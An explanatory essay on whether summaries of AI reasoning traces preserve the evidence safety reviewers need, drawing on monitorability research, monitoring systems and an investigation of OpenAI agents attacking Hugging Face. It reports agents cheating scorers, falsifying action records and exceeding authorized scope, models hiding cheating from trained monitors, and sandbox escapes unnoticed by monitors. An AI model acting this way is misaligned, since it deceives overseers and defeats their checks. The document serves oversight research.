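# Do summaries of AI reasoning keep what a safety reviewer needs?

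## What a reasoning summary is and what a reviewer looks for in it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, or the raw trace, and it can run to tens of thousands of words. A reasoning summary is a shorter text that stands in for the raw trace. The model that writes the summary, called the summarizer, is usually not the one that did the reasoning. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all withhold raw traces from ordinary customers, so most people who read a leading commercial model's reasoning, including many outside safety researchers, see a summary.

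Safety researchers care about this text because a model sometimes writes in its working what it leaves out of its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations recommended more work on watching traces for the intent to misbehave. They also warned that the method misses some misbehavior and may be fragile. A person who does this reading is a safety reviewer, and looks for signs of misbehavior, deception, cheating or dangerous content. A monitor is a model that does the same job automatically and flags cases for people. Using one leading model to check the actions and reasoning of another is now typical practice, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government.)

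A long reasoning trace may contain thousands of harmless sentences and only one that would concern a reviewer. The reviewer needs the summary to include what that sentence says.

### One request, from prompt to reader

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, gives a small example. A developer asks Claude, the company's model, for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, with the setting for summarized thinking turned on. Claude writes its raw trace on Anthropic's servers. A different model summarizes the trace fast enough for the developer to watch the summary arrive piece by piece, and Claude never receives the summary.

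The developer gets back two blocks of text, one with the summary and one with the answer. The summary mentions the Euclidean algorithm, then gives three lines of division and the result, 21. The summary block also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, a long string of characters that the developer's software must send back unchanged when a conversation involves tools or continues over several turns. The server then decrypts it. The developer therefore holds the whole raw trace, but only Anthropic can read it. Anthropic bills for the full reasoning rather than the summary, so the developer can roughly estimate from the bill how much text the summary replaced, but can't tell what that text contained.

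The difference doesn't matter when the task is to find a greatest common divisor. But suppose the developer asks Claude to repair a program until it passes its tests. Halfway through a long trace, Claude writes that editing the test file would be quicker than fixing the program, then drops the idea and fixes the program. A summary might read, "Examined the failing tests and compared several possible fixes." This is accurate, but it omits the idea of editing the test file, so a reviewer who saw only that line would look no further.

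### Summaries for users, for safety staff and for evaluators

Customers first saw reasoning summaries on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI published a few raw traces as samples and said users would otherwise get a model-generated summary, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the hidden text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the company switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models in May 2025. As of June 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* stated that a different model summarized Claude 4's thinking, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned the full text. Google also introduced summaries for its Gemini 2.5 models in May 2025.

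The companies have since begun to show even less, and by default a developer now generally gets no reasoning at all. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's developer guide, and Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

| Company | By default | If the developer asks | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An empty field on newer models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | A summary or, in a beta version, only short progress notes between tool calls | Encrypted copy only |
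| Google | The answer alone | A summary, which can come back empty | Encrypted form only |
| OpenAI | The answer alone | A summary, on models that support it | Encrypted copy only, on request |

The defaults matter when a developer has to investigate an incident. A developer who left them unchanged will find answers, a record of tool calls and, at best, encrypted text that only the company can open. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer doesn't solve this, because Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse. Developers do overlook these settings. In *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks why summaries never appear in the logs, and the reply quotes the rule that OpenAI includes them only when the developer opts in.

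A company's own safety staff have access to the raw traces, but there can be too many to read. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI reported that it had added monitoring for misaligned behavior, based on its internal system, to all tool-using work the model does for outside customers. That is more text than people can read. A digest for safety staff is a short account, written by a model, of one or more traces, which people use to decide which cases to open. Unlike customers who receive a commercial summary, safety staff can have the model look for trouble in the full text, and they can check the source if they doubt the digest.

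Evaluators also need summaries because they test models as agents, which work through long tasks in many steps using tools. One run can last for hours and mix reasoning with commands, program output and web pages, so a model condenses it to help a person find the parts worth reading. The quality of that summary depends on what the evaluator received. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, reported in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that it received unsummarized traces for GPT-5 but only summarized ones for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Any digest of a Claude run in that project would therefore have been a summary of summaries. Evaluators who rely on the ordinary customer interface may get even less. AISI found that up to 80% of GPT-6 Astra's summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, according to the model card as quoted by The Stack.

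Evidence about one of these texts does not apply to the others. Anthropic promises customers that summarization preserves the "key ideas" of the thinking. If a model repairing a program briefly considers editing a test file and then drops the thought, that thought is not obviously a key idea of the trace, but leaving it out of a digest for safety staff would defeat the digest's only purpose.

### What a reviewer looks for

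Recent models are harder to review by their actions alone. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of the total.

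The written reasoning can show what the actions conceal. A reviewer reads it for roughly six kinds of content. The example lines are invented.

- A plan to cheat a test. "The grader only compares the last line, so I can print the expected value and skip the calculation."
- Awareness of a test. "These customer names look made up. This is probably an evaluation, so I'll take the cautious option."
- A deception that the model considers, whether or not it goes through with it. "I could report that the backup worked, since they are unlikely to check."
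- Hazardous detail, which can appear in the trace even when the answer is a refusal. "I know which supplier sells this without asking for a licence, but I'll keep that out of the reply."
- Use of data that the model should not have. "The answer key is in this folder, and it gives C for question 14."
- A hedge or cue that shows where an answer came from. "I don't actually remember this figure; the user's note suggests 12%, so I'll go with that."

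Some of what a reviewer looks for is common and some is rare. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A summary that drops one such remark loses little if the model makes the same remark in nearly every run. Cheating, however, can occur in just one episode. AISI describes a cybersecurity evaluation that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, even running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI also built a monitor to find cheating across its runs and checked it against cases people had identified by hand, but still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds.

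Unlike that episode, much of what is on the list leaves no evidence outside the reasoning. A deception that the model considers and rejects changes neither the answer nor any action, so a reviewer could learn of it only from the trace. A summary meant to explain how the model reached its answer can reasonably omit it as a dead end. The hedge is easy to lose for a different reason, because it may be half a sentence inside an otherwise ordinary step. For example, "The user's note suggests 12%, so I'll go with that" can easily become "Settled on 12%", which no longer shows that the model was guessing.

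When a model's reasoning contains hazardous detail, the summary a customer should see conflicts with what a reviewer needs. Anthropic says it summarizes reasoning partly to prevent misuse, and a public summary should leave out details such as the name of a careless supplier. The reviewer doesn't need the name either, but does need to know that the model had it and wrote it in its reasoning.

### Two places where content is lost

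A neural network computes with numbers, and the trace is text it produces along the way. Trace faithfulness means that the raw trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Summary faithfulness means that the raw trace supports everything in the summary. Either can fail without the other. An accurate summary of a misleading trace repeats the misleading account. A careless summary can also omit the one revealing sentence from a faithful trace.

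The best-known early evidence on trace faithfulness is an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2025. Researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, confirmed that the hints had influenced the models' answers, and counted how often the traces mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. For a more worrying class of hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, the rates were 41% and 19%. The raw traces therefore usually lacked the sentence a reviewer would most want, even before any summarization. Brevity does not explain the omissions, since the traces that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it. Anthropic acknowledged that the experiment was limited because it covered only two models and used questions easy enough that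 the models may not have needed written reasoning to answer them.

Both models are now far behind the leading ones, and the concern has shifted to how much a model can do without writing anything down. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported AISI's finding that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. With no written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes, 凤凰网科技 reports. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*,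 a separate study on a broader set of tasks, reached a similar figure, probably between 15 and 40 minutes, though the model nearly exhausted the test questions and the estimate is rough. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their traces. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, without such instructions. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI studied the same two abilities, reasoning without text and control over the text, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable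 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Despite these limits, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or requires a long stretch of reasoning. A trace can also help a reviewer without being a complete record of the computation. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers found that a weak monitor oversaw a strong agent better when it could read the agent's trace. But a summarizer can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote in its trace.

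An atomic statement is the smallest piece of text that a reader can check as true or false by itself. Coverage is the share of the trace's atomic statements that the summary keeps. An omission is content in the trace that the summary leaves out. A hallucination is content in the summary that the trace does not support.

If a trace contains 500 atomic statements, one of them suspicious, and a summary keeps 50, coverage is 10%. A summarizer that chose statements without regard to their content would omit the suspicious one nine times out of ten, without any bias against it. Selective omission is worse, because the summarizer keeps suspicious statements less often than ordinary statements of similar length and position, say 2% of the time against 10%. A summarizer instructed to look for trouble might instead keep the suspicious statement most of the time at the same overall coverage. Researchers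 can test which of these a summarizer does by deliberately placing a suspicious statement, called a seeded step, in a trace and checking whether the summary includes it.

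## The case for relying on summaries

People who defend summaries argue that raw traces are too long, and sometimes too garbled, to read in bulk. A summary may omit the one worrying sentence in a trace, but a reviewer who has no time to read the full trace will miss that sentence too. Defenders say a good summary helps the reviewer find what matters. They also argue that a company that shows users a summary doesn't have to train the raw trace to look presentable, and that raw text can expose private data, dangerous detail and methods that rivals could copy.

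Some of these are reasons to give a summary to customers, and others to give one to a safety reviewer. The two kinds are easy to confuse because companies tend to offer them together.

### Length and legibility

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two reasoning models that anyone can download and run. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the smaller model wrote on average more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per problem. A reviewer would need roughly an hour to read the reasoning for one problem, and most of a working week to read it for thirty.

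The work of agents is even harder to check. OpenAI has written that having people check an agent's work by hand "almost certainly won't scale", and gives the example of reviewing more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a programmer more skilled than the reviewer. OpenAI's own researchers ran into this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues summarized most of a run in which a model cheated on a coding task, because the run was too long to print. But they quoted the trace word for word where the model considered a way to "fudge" the task by making a checking function always return true.

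Google's argument for summaries is about ordinary users. In May 2025 it replaced the raw traces in AI Studio, its website for developers, with summaries, as its *Gemini API I/O updates* announced. Developers protested in *Massive Regression*, a thread on the company's forum. Logan Kilpatrick, whom VentureBeat identifies as a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied that very few people read the raw text in the Gemini app and that summaries made a better product there. But he agreed that developers had good uses for the raw text, and said he could imagine raw thoughts becoming "a critical requirement of all AI systems" as models do more of their work while reasoning. The claim that few people read raw traces therefore holds for chat app users but not for the developers who complained, and a safety reviewer has more in common with those developers.

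The complaint that traces are garbled has less support. In *What Is Reasoning*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) observes that the traces of openly available models can be "long and confusing", and considers this probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see. But OpenAI has found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", though it warns that this may not last. If traces did become hard to follow, summaries might not help, because the summarizer would have to work from the same garbled text, and a fluent summary would hide from the reader that the original no longer made sense.

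The better argument for summaries is that the traces are too long for people to read them all, but a model still can. Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older and weaker OpenAI model, read entire runs, including the reasoning, and flag the suspicious ones. With thousands of traces and only a handful of reviewers, some model has to screen the traces first, but it could send reviewers a flag and a link to the original instead of a summary.

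### Directing a reviewer's attention

Google's announcement *Gemini 2.5* introduced its reasoning summaries and promised that they would include headers, key details and notes on the model's actions, such as its use of tools. Google hoped the summaries would make its models easier to understand and debug. A developer may well find out why an agent called the wrong tool faster from a summary with headings than from forty pages of reasoning.

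Anthropic has gone further and built a monitoring system that relies on summaries. The system watches for abuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer, which Anthropic introduced in October 2024. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described it in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. The usual safeguard is a classifier, a model that scores one interaction at a time for harm. But a single request to click a button on a website looks the same whether it comes from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. Classifiers also tend to find only the harms that their developers trained them to find.

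Anthropic's system works at two levels. At the first, a model summarizes a single interaction (a prompt and Claude's response). The interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary can run to a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, any real-world effects, and details such as the language used. Anthropic has not published the exact instructions, to make the summarizer harder to attack.

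A model can read hundreds of these short summaries at once. At the second level, a model reads a batch of them, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the kinds of use it finds and the harm they might do. In the click-farm case, each first-level summary might describe one harmless click, while the report would describe a user who had asked for the same click several hundred times. The report also cites representative interactions so that a person can check the originals.

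To decide which reports people should read, Anthropic has the summarizer assign each one a harm tier from a list that gives examples of each tier. Anthropic also instructs it to flag plainly harmful use that the list doesn't explicitly cover, and it did so when users tried to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules, reviews what the system flags and can warn or ban the user. The summaries have the same access restrictions as the original text. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behavior the team had seen was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces.

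The team also checked the first-level summaries against the originals, using real interactions and ones in which Anthropic's testers had tried to provoke misuse. Raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. The summarizer was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old, so a current model might do better.

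These are good results, but a summarizer can have a high average and still miss rare content. If 10 interactions in 1,000 contain something a reviewer needs to know, a summarizer that left it out of all 10 and made no other mistakes would still produce complete summaries 99% of the time. Anthropic's sample was a better test than this example because it deliberately included attempted misuse, but the published figures do not separate the harmful interactions from the rest.

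Sumers and colleagues call the second-level reports highly reliable but give no error rate for them. Their checking procedure was also much better at catching false alarms than omissions. A reviewer read the report first, then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others only if the report seemed to show a violation. Anthropic then compared the system's harm ratings with the reviewers' judgments. If a report had left out the evidence of harm, the reviewer would have had no reason to open the original interactions.

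The system's task is also easier than summarizing reasoning. It looks for misuse by customers, which shows in their requests and in Claude's actions, and it was designed for harms that form patterns across many actions. If the first level loses ten clicks out of several hundred, the second will still find the click farm. But a model that briefly considers editing a test file may write only one sentence about it, and if the first summary drops that sentence, the second level cannot recover it.

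A monitor can also pass on excerpts instead of a summary. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that monitors often detect sabotage better when they see less of an agent's run. In one setting, having one model pick out relevant excerpts for another to judge raised detection by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method. Excerpts keep the original wording, so the judge still sees the hedge in a phrase such as "the user's note suggests 12%". These results support the view that selecting text helps a monitor, but they don't show that paraphrasing helps, or that human reviewers would also catch more problems in a shortened text.

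### Keeping training pressure off the raw trace

The argument most specific to AI safety is that showing users summaries protects the raw trace for everyone else who reads it. Companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the score depends partly on how the trace reads, the model learns to write traces that read well, whatever it is doing.

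OpenAI argued for showing customers a summary when it released o1-preview in 2024. It hoped to monitor the model's reasoning trace for signs such as an attempt to manipulate the user, and said this would work only if the model had "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". OpenAI therefore could not train the trace to follow its content policies or please its customers, and it did not want customers to see a trace without that training, so it showed them a summary instead. It acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

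Baker and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks for help making a dangerous chemical, and the model reveals something about the material in its reasoning before deciding to refuse. If users could read that reasoning, the company would have to make it comply with its policies. Training the reasoning to comply might also teach the model to keep harmful intentions out of it. If a second model writes a summary for the user, the company doesn't have to train the reasoning this way.

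The same paper shows how much less cheating a monitor catches when it can't read the model's reasoning. While OpenAI was training what was then its most capable model, the model found two ways to cheat on coding tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the testing software skip them. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and final output caught 60% of these cheats. It caught 95% when it could also read the reasoning, though its precision was slightly lower (77%, compared with 81% without the reasoning).

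In a second experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced model and lowered its reward when a monitor found cheating in its reasoning. With a small amount of this training, the model became more capable without cheating more than a model trained in the usual way. With more training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor read innocent-looking reasoning followed by a cheat.

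This is good evidence that training against a monitor can ruin a reasoning trace. It is less direct evidence about training a model to make its traces presentable to customers, because the experiment penalized the model for revealing that it was cheating, not for writing rude remarks or unsafe chemistry. Training for presentability could plausibly have the same effect, since it also penalizes the model for writing down certain thoughts, but the experiment didn't test this.

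Showing users a summary also removes only one source of pressure on the trace. Baker and colleagues list two others. A company may train on the trace because doing so seems to produce a better-behaved model, or shorten it because tokens cost money. They say summaries can't so easily replace those gains, and developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable. Pressure can also be accidental. OpenAI has disclosed that automated graders had access to the raw traces during some of the training of its recent models.

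OpenAI followed the same policy with the gpt-oss models. Anyone who runs these models can read their traces. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the traces so that developers could build monitors on them and researchers could study them. It also warned that the traces can contain hallucinated content and language that does not meet its safety standards, and advised developers to filter, moderate or summarize them before showing them to users.

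With the gpt-oss models, OpenAI left the reasoning traces untrained, let outside researchers read them in full, and recommended showing users a cleaned-up version. The pressure to train traces is a strong reason to give users a summary, but this release shows that it is not a reason to withhold the raw trace from a reviewer. A defender of withholding could answer that reviewers create pressure too, because a company may want to train away embarrassing lines that outside researchers publish. Baker and colleagues have a related worry about their own work, that repairing only the flaws a monitor finds could gradually favor models whose cheating the monitor can't find, though they had seen no evidence of this.

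### Private data, hazardous detail and copying

A model's reasoning can contain information that shouldn't appear in any answer. An agent that sorts a customer's email, for example, might copy out a home address while deciding which message to open. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to developers, warns that encrypted reasoning can contain private information that a developer who inspects a transcript won't see. On several recent models, Anthropic therefore lets only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked one, use it in later requests, which keeps a leaked transcript from exposing that information.

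Hazardous detail calls for similar care, and Anthropic sometimes redacts parts of Claude's reasoning for safety. It may then return the redacted text as a separate encrypted block, labeled as redacted. This is better for a reviewer than an ordinary omission, because the reviewer can't read the block but knows it is there and can ask about it. A summarizer trained to leave out disallowed content may give no sign that it left anything out.

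Companies also have good evidence that rivals want their models' reasoning. Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger one, can save a competitor much of the cost of developing the same abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used some of these exchanges to generate written reasoning for training, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to get Gemini to reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google says it recognized the attempt in real time and protected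 the traces.

Anthropic presents this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a model trained on copied output may acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards. That concern is fair, but withholding traces gives only partial protection. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and, by Anthropic's account, targeted coding and tool use. A competitor can learn a good deal about both from the model's answers and actions, which customers receive anyway.

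Safety review is also very different from copying on this scale. A few vetted people reading several hundred traces under a confidentiality agreement would give a competitor almost nothing to train on. OpenAI evidently accepted the risk when it gave METR unsummarized traces for GPT-5. Privacy is harder to set aside, because a customer's home address is still private when a safety reviewer reads it. But Anthropic's monitoring system suggests a workable arrangement, in which reviewers mostly read summaries and open the originals only when they have a reason to.

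### What the case assumes

All of this depends on the summarizer being able to identify what matters. Anthropic's monitoring system comes closest to this, because its designers told the summarizer which harms to look for and asked it to flag others. But the harms were things a customer might do. To catch a model that considers lying about a backup, the system would need instructions that cover such behavior, and the summarizer would have to recognize it, perhaps from half a sentence. The summaries that customers get have a different purpose, and neither Anthropic's nor Google's description of them mentions signs of misbehavior.

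The case also assumes that someone still holds the raw text. A reviewer on Anthropic's Safeguards team who doubts a report can open the interactions behind it, and much of the system's credibility comes from that. An outside researcher with a commercial summary can only ask the company to check the raw text, and the company may not have kept it. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) restates OpenAI's promise to eligible business customers that it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. Automated safety checks still run on each interaction during processing. But if the promise also covers the reasoning behind those responses, the only copy left afterwards would be the encrypted one, and only if the customer had requested and kept it.

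## The case for giving reviewers the raw reasoning

An outside researcher who has only a commercial summary of a model's reasoning cannot tell whether the summarizer left out a sentence that mattered. The researcher therefore has to trust both the summarizer and the company that instructs it, which is often the company under review.

METR has pressed hardest for outside access to raw reasoning. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and METR called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish how an agent's reasoning evolved and whether the agent took active steps to deceive people. AISI also counts understanding an incident afterwards as part of oversight, along with stopping an agent before it does harm. Elizabeth Barnes of METR and Mikita Balesni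 of Apollo Research, another organisation that tests leading models, helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called for investment in monitoring reasoning traces. Both investigation and monitoring depend on someone being able to read the reasoning.

### What METR did with raw traces

A model may fail a capability test on purpose to look less capable than it is. A deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest one, so the best direct evidence is what the model wrote while it worked. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it had a model review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist", which made it more confident that the monitoring results weren't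 misleading. It again combined reasoning traces with statements from OpenAI when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

OpenAI also provided raw traces for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. So a cheat that a reviewer misses can also distort the measurement of what a model can do. But METR does not report how many cheats it detected through the reasoning,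 and its published examples would leave signs in the model's actions too.

METR also found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly overtly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. It partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against the trace. METR wrote that it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer of these tendencies, since the model might have learned to evade detection. This kind of inference is harder to make from summaries, because a clean summary could mean that the model behaved well, that it hid its intentions, or that the summarizer dropped the evidence. Reading the raw trace rules out the last possibility.

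Two other METR projects provide less evidence about the value of traces. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. METR mainly concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without people's knowledge, and plausibly had a motive to do so (*Progress Report*, 2026). Because METR's access went well beyond reasoning, the finding can't show how useful the traces alone were. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on difficult AI research tasks, with access over 10 business days. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, the task for which raw reasoning would matter most.

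In its accounts of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR does not address whether summaries would have been enough. Its work is good evidence that evaluators use raw traces and find misbehavior in them, but a summarizer with good instructions might have reported the same cases.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken that way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

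OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for six days. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts containing each agent's actions and raw reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. OpenAI said they were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

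Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. From the agents' actions alone, the natural guess was that they wanted to steal answers. The conclusion was based partly on the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, of which 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 showed interest in finding solutions or records of other agents' runs. Understanding the scorer was the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. However, a model sorted the transcripts, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. They also thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The agents' messages also supported the conclusion about the scorer, so it does not depend entirely on the reasoning.

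The reasoning mattered more for deciding whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Someone who saw only the actions could have argued that the agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise.

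The reasoning also changed how the investigators understood the agents' attempts at concealment. In at least 96 transcripts, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts, although the falsification looks like an effort to deceive OpenAI's staff. The agents showed little interest in manipulating their reasoning, and a search of all the transcripts found no plans to do so. The reasoning was therefore still useful where the record of actions was partly false.

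Future investigators may have less evidence of AI misbehavior than recent ones did. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that reasoning traces and logs from recent incidents contained a great deal of evidence, which made the misbehavior much easier to notice. He argues that companies should treat the systems that record and display this material as critical to security, because an agent might learn to tamper with them.

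The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human, and found between three and six. None followed through. One had found evidence of a serious security breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user. Avoid use secrets." A summary could accurately report that the agent found exposed secrets and decided not to use them, but omit the five words that show it considered telling someone. This is strong evidence that an important clue can be very short, though the investigators did not test how often a summarizer would lose one.

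### When motive depends on a word

One agent considered loading some code in a different way that would be "less suspicious". If this meant less suspicious to a person, it would be one of the few signs that an agent was trying to evade human detection. The model that analyzed the transcript interpreted it as a reference to an automatic filter that rejected malicious-looking web addresses. Readers would need the surrounding text to judge, and the public doesn't have it. The published line is itself a paraphrase, because OpenAI limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

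Another agent considered keeping a method to itself for a while "to avoid swarm and service patch". Wijk and colleagues were unsure whether "service patch" meant only a software repair or, loosely, a wider human response.

The investigators had spent days with the material and still found some passages hard to paraphrase. They marked one paraphrase as low confidence because the agent might have been planning to redirect its own submission or to intercept commands from the scorer. They left out another passage to avoid "a false sense of precision". A summarizer has to make similar choices throughout a long trace, and a summary in ordinary prose won't show where the summarizer guessed.

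This is probably the best-supported argument for raw traces. In these cases the original left the motive unclear, and a paraphrase would have made it seem clear. Outside research, this would matter if an incident led to a lawsuit, because a paraphrase by the defendant's own model would be poor evidence of what an agent had intended. In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in AI capabilities must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize AI.

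### A second model that can fail

Wijk and colleagues could not read 1,300 enormous transcripts themselves, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts and write up the results. In practice, they had to defer to these agents a good deal. They were therefore often reading summaries too, but they could go back to the transcripts.

The investigators sometimes found worse behavior than the analysis agents' write-ups suggested. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and labeled it "isolated diagnostics". The analysis agent that described this did not make clear that the behavior was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and said the first might have overstated the concern, since the attacker had approval from other agents on the message board. The investigators found that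 GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. They saw no evidence that it misled them on purpose, but they could not rule it out, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model.

Other errors were more ordinary. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when making a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of these errors, even though the originals were available.

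Raw traces also let a reviewer search again for something new. An early search for deception missed the falsified command results. After the investigators came across some examples, they ran a new search for tampering, and follow-up work identified the 96 transcripts. Even the tampering search missed falsifications by the agent that had founded the main message board. Summaries written for the deception search would probably have been little use in the search for tampering.

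This is direct evidence that a model can mislead people when it condenses another model's reasoning. It is less certain how far this applies to commercial summaries, which are shorter and serve a different purpose. Changing the instructions improved the results somewhat, so some of the failures may be fixable, but an outsider who receives only a finished summary can't change the instructions.

### Who decides what outsiders can find

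A company that controls the summarizer also controls what outsiders can learn from it. Even a company that is trying to help can leave out relevant material, as OpenAI did when it selected transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation. It first provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later found that the combined set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the investigators' third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board, and the share rose to slightly over 90%.

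Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's openness, but they learned only during the third visit that agents had successfully falsified command results. A summarizer similarly selects what to include from each trace. The investigators could measure what was missing by tracing a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, but a reviewer who has only a summary can't do that check.

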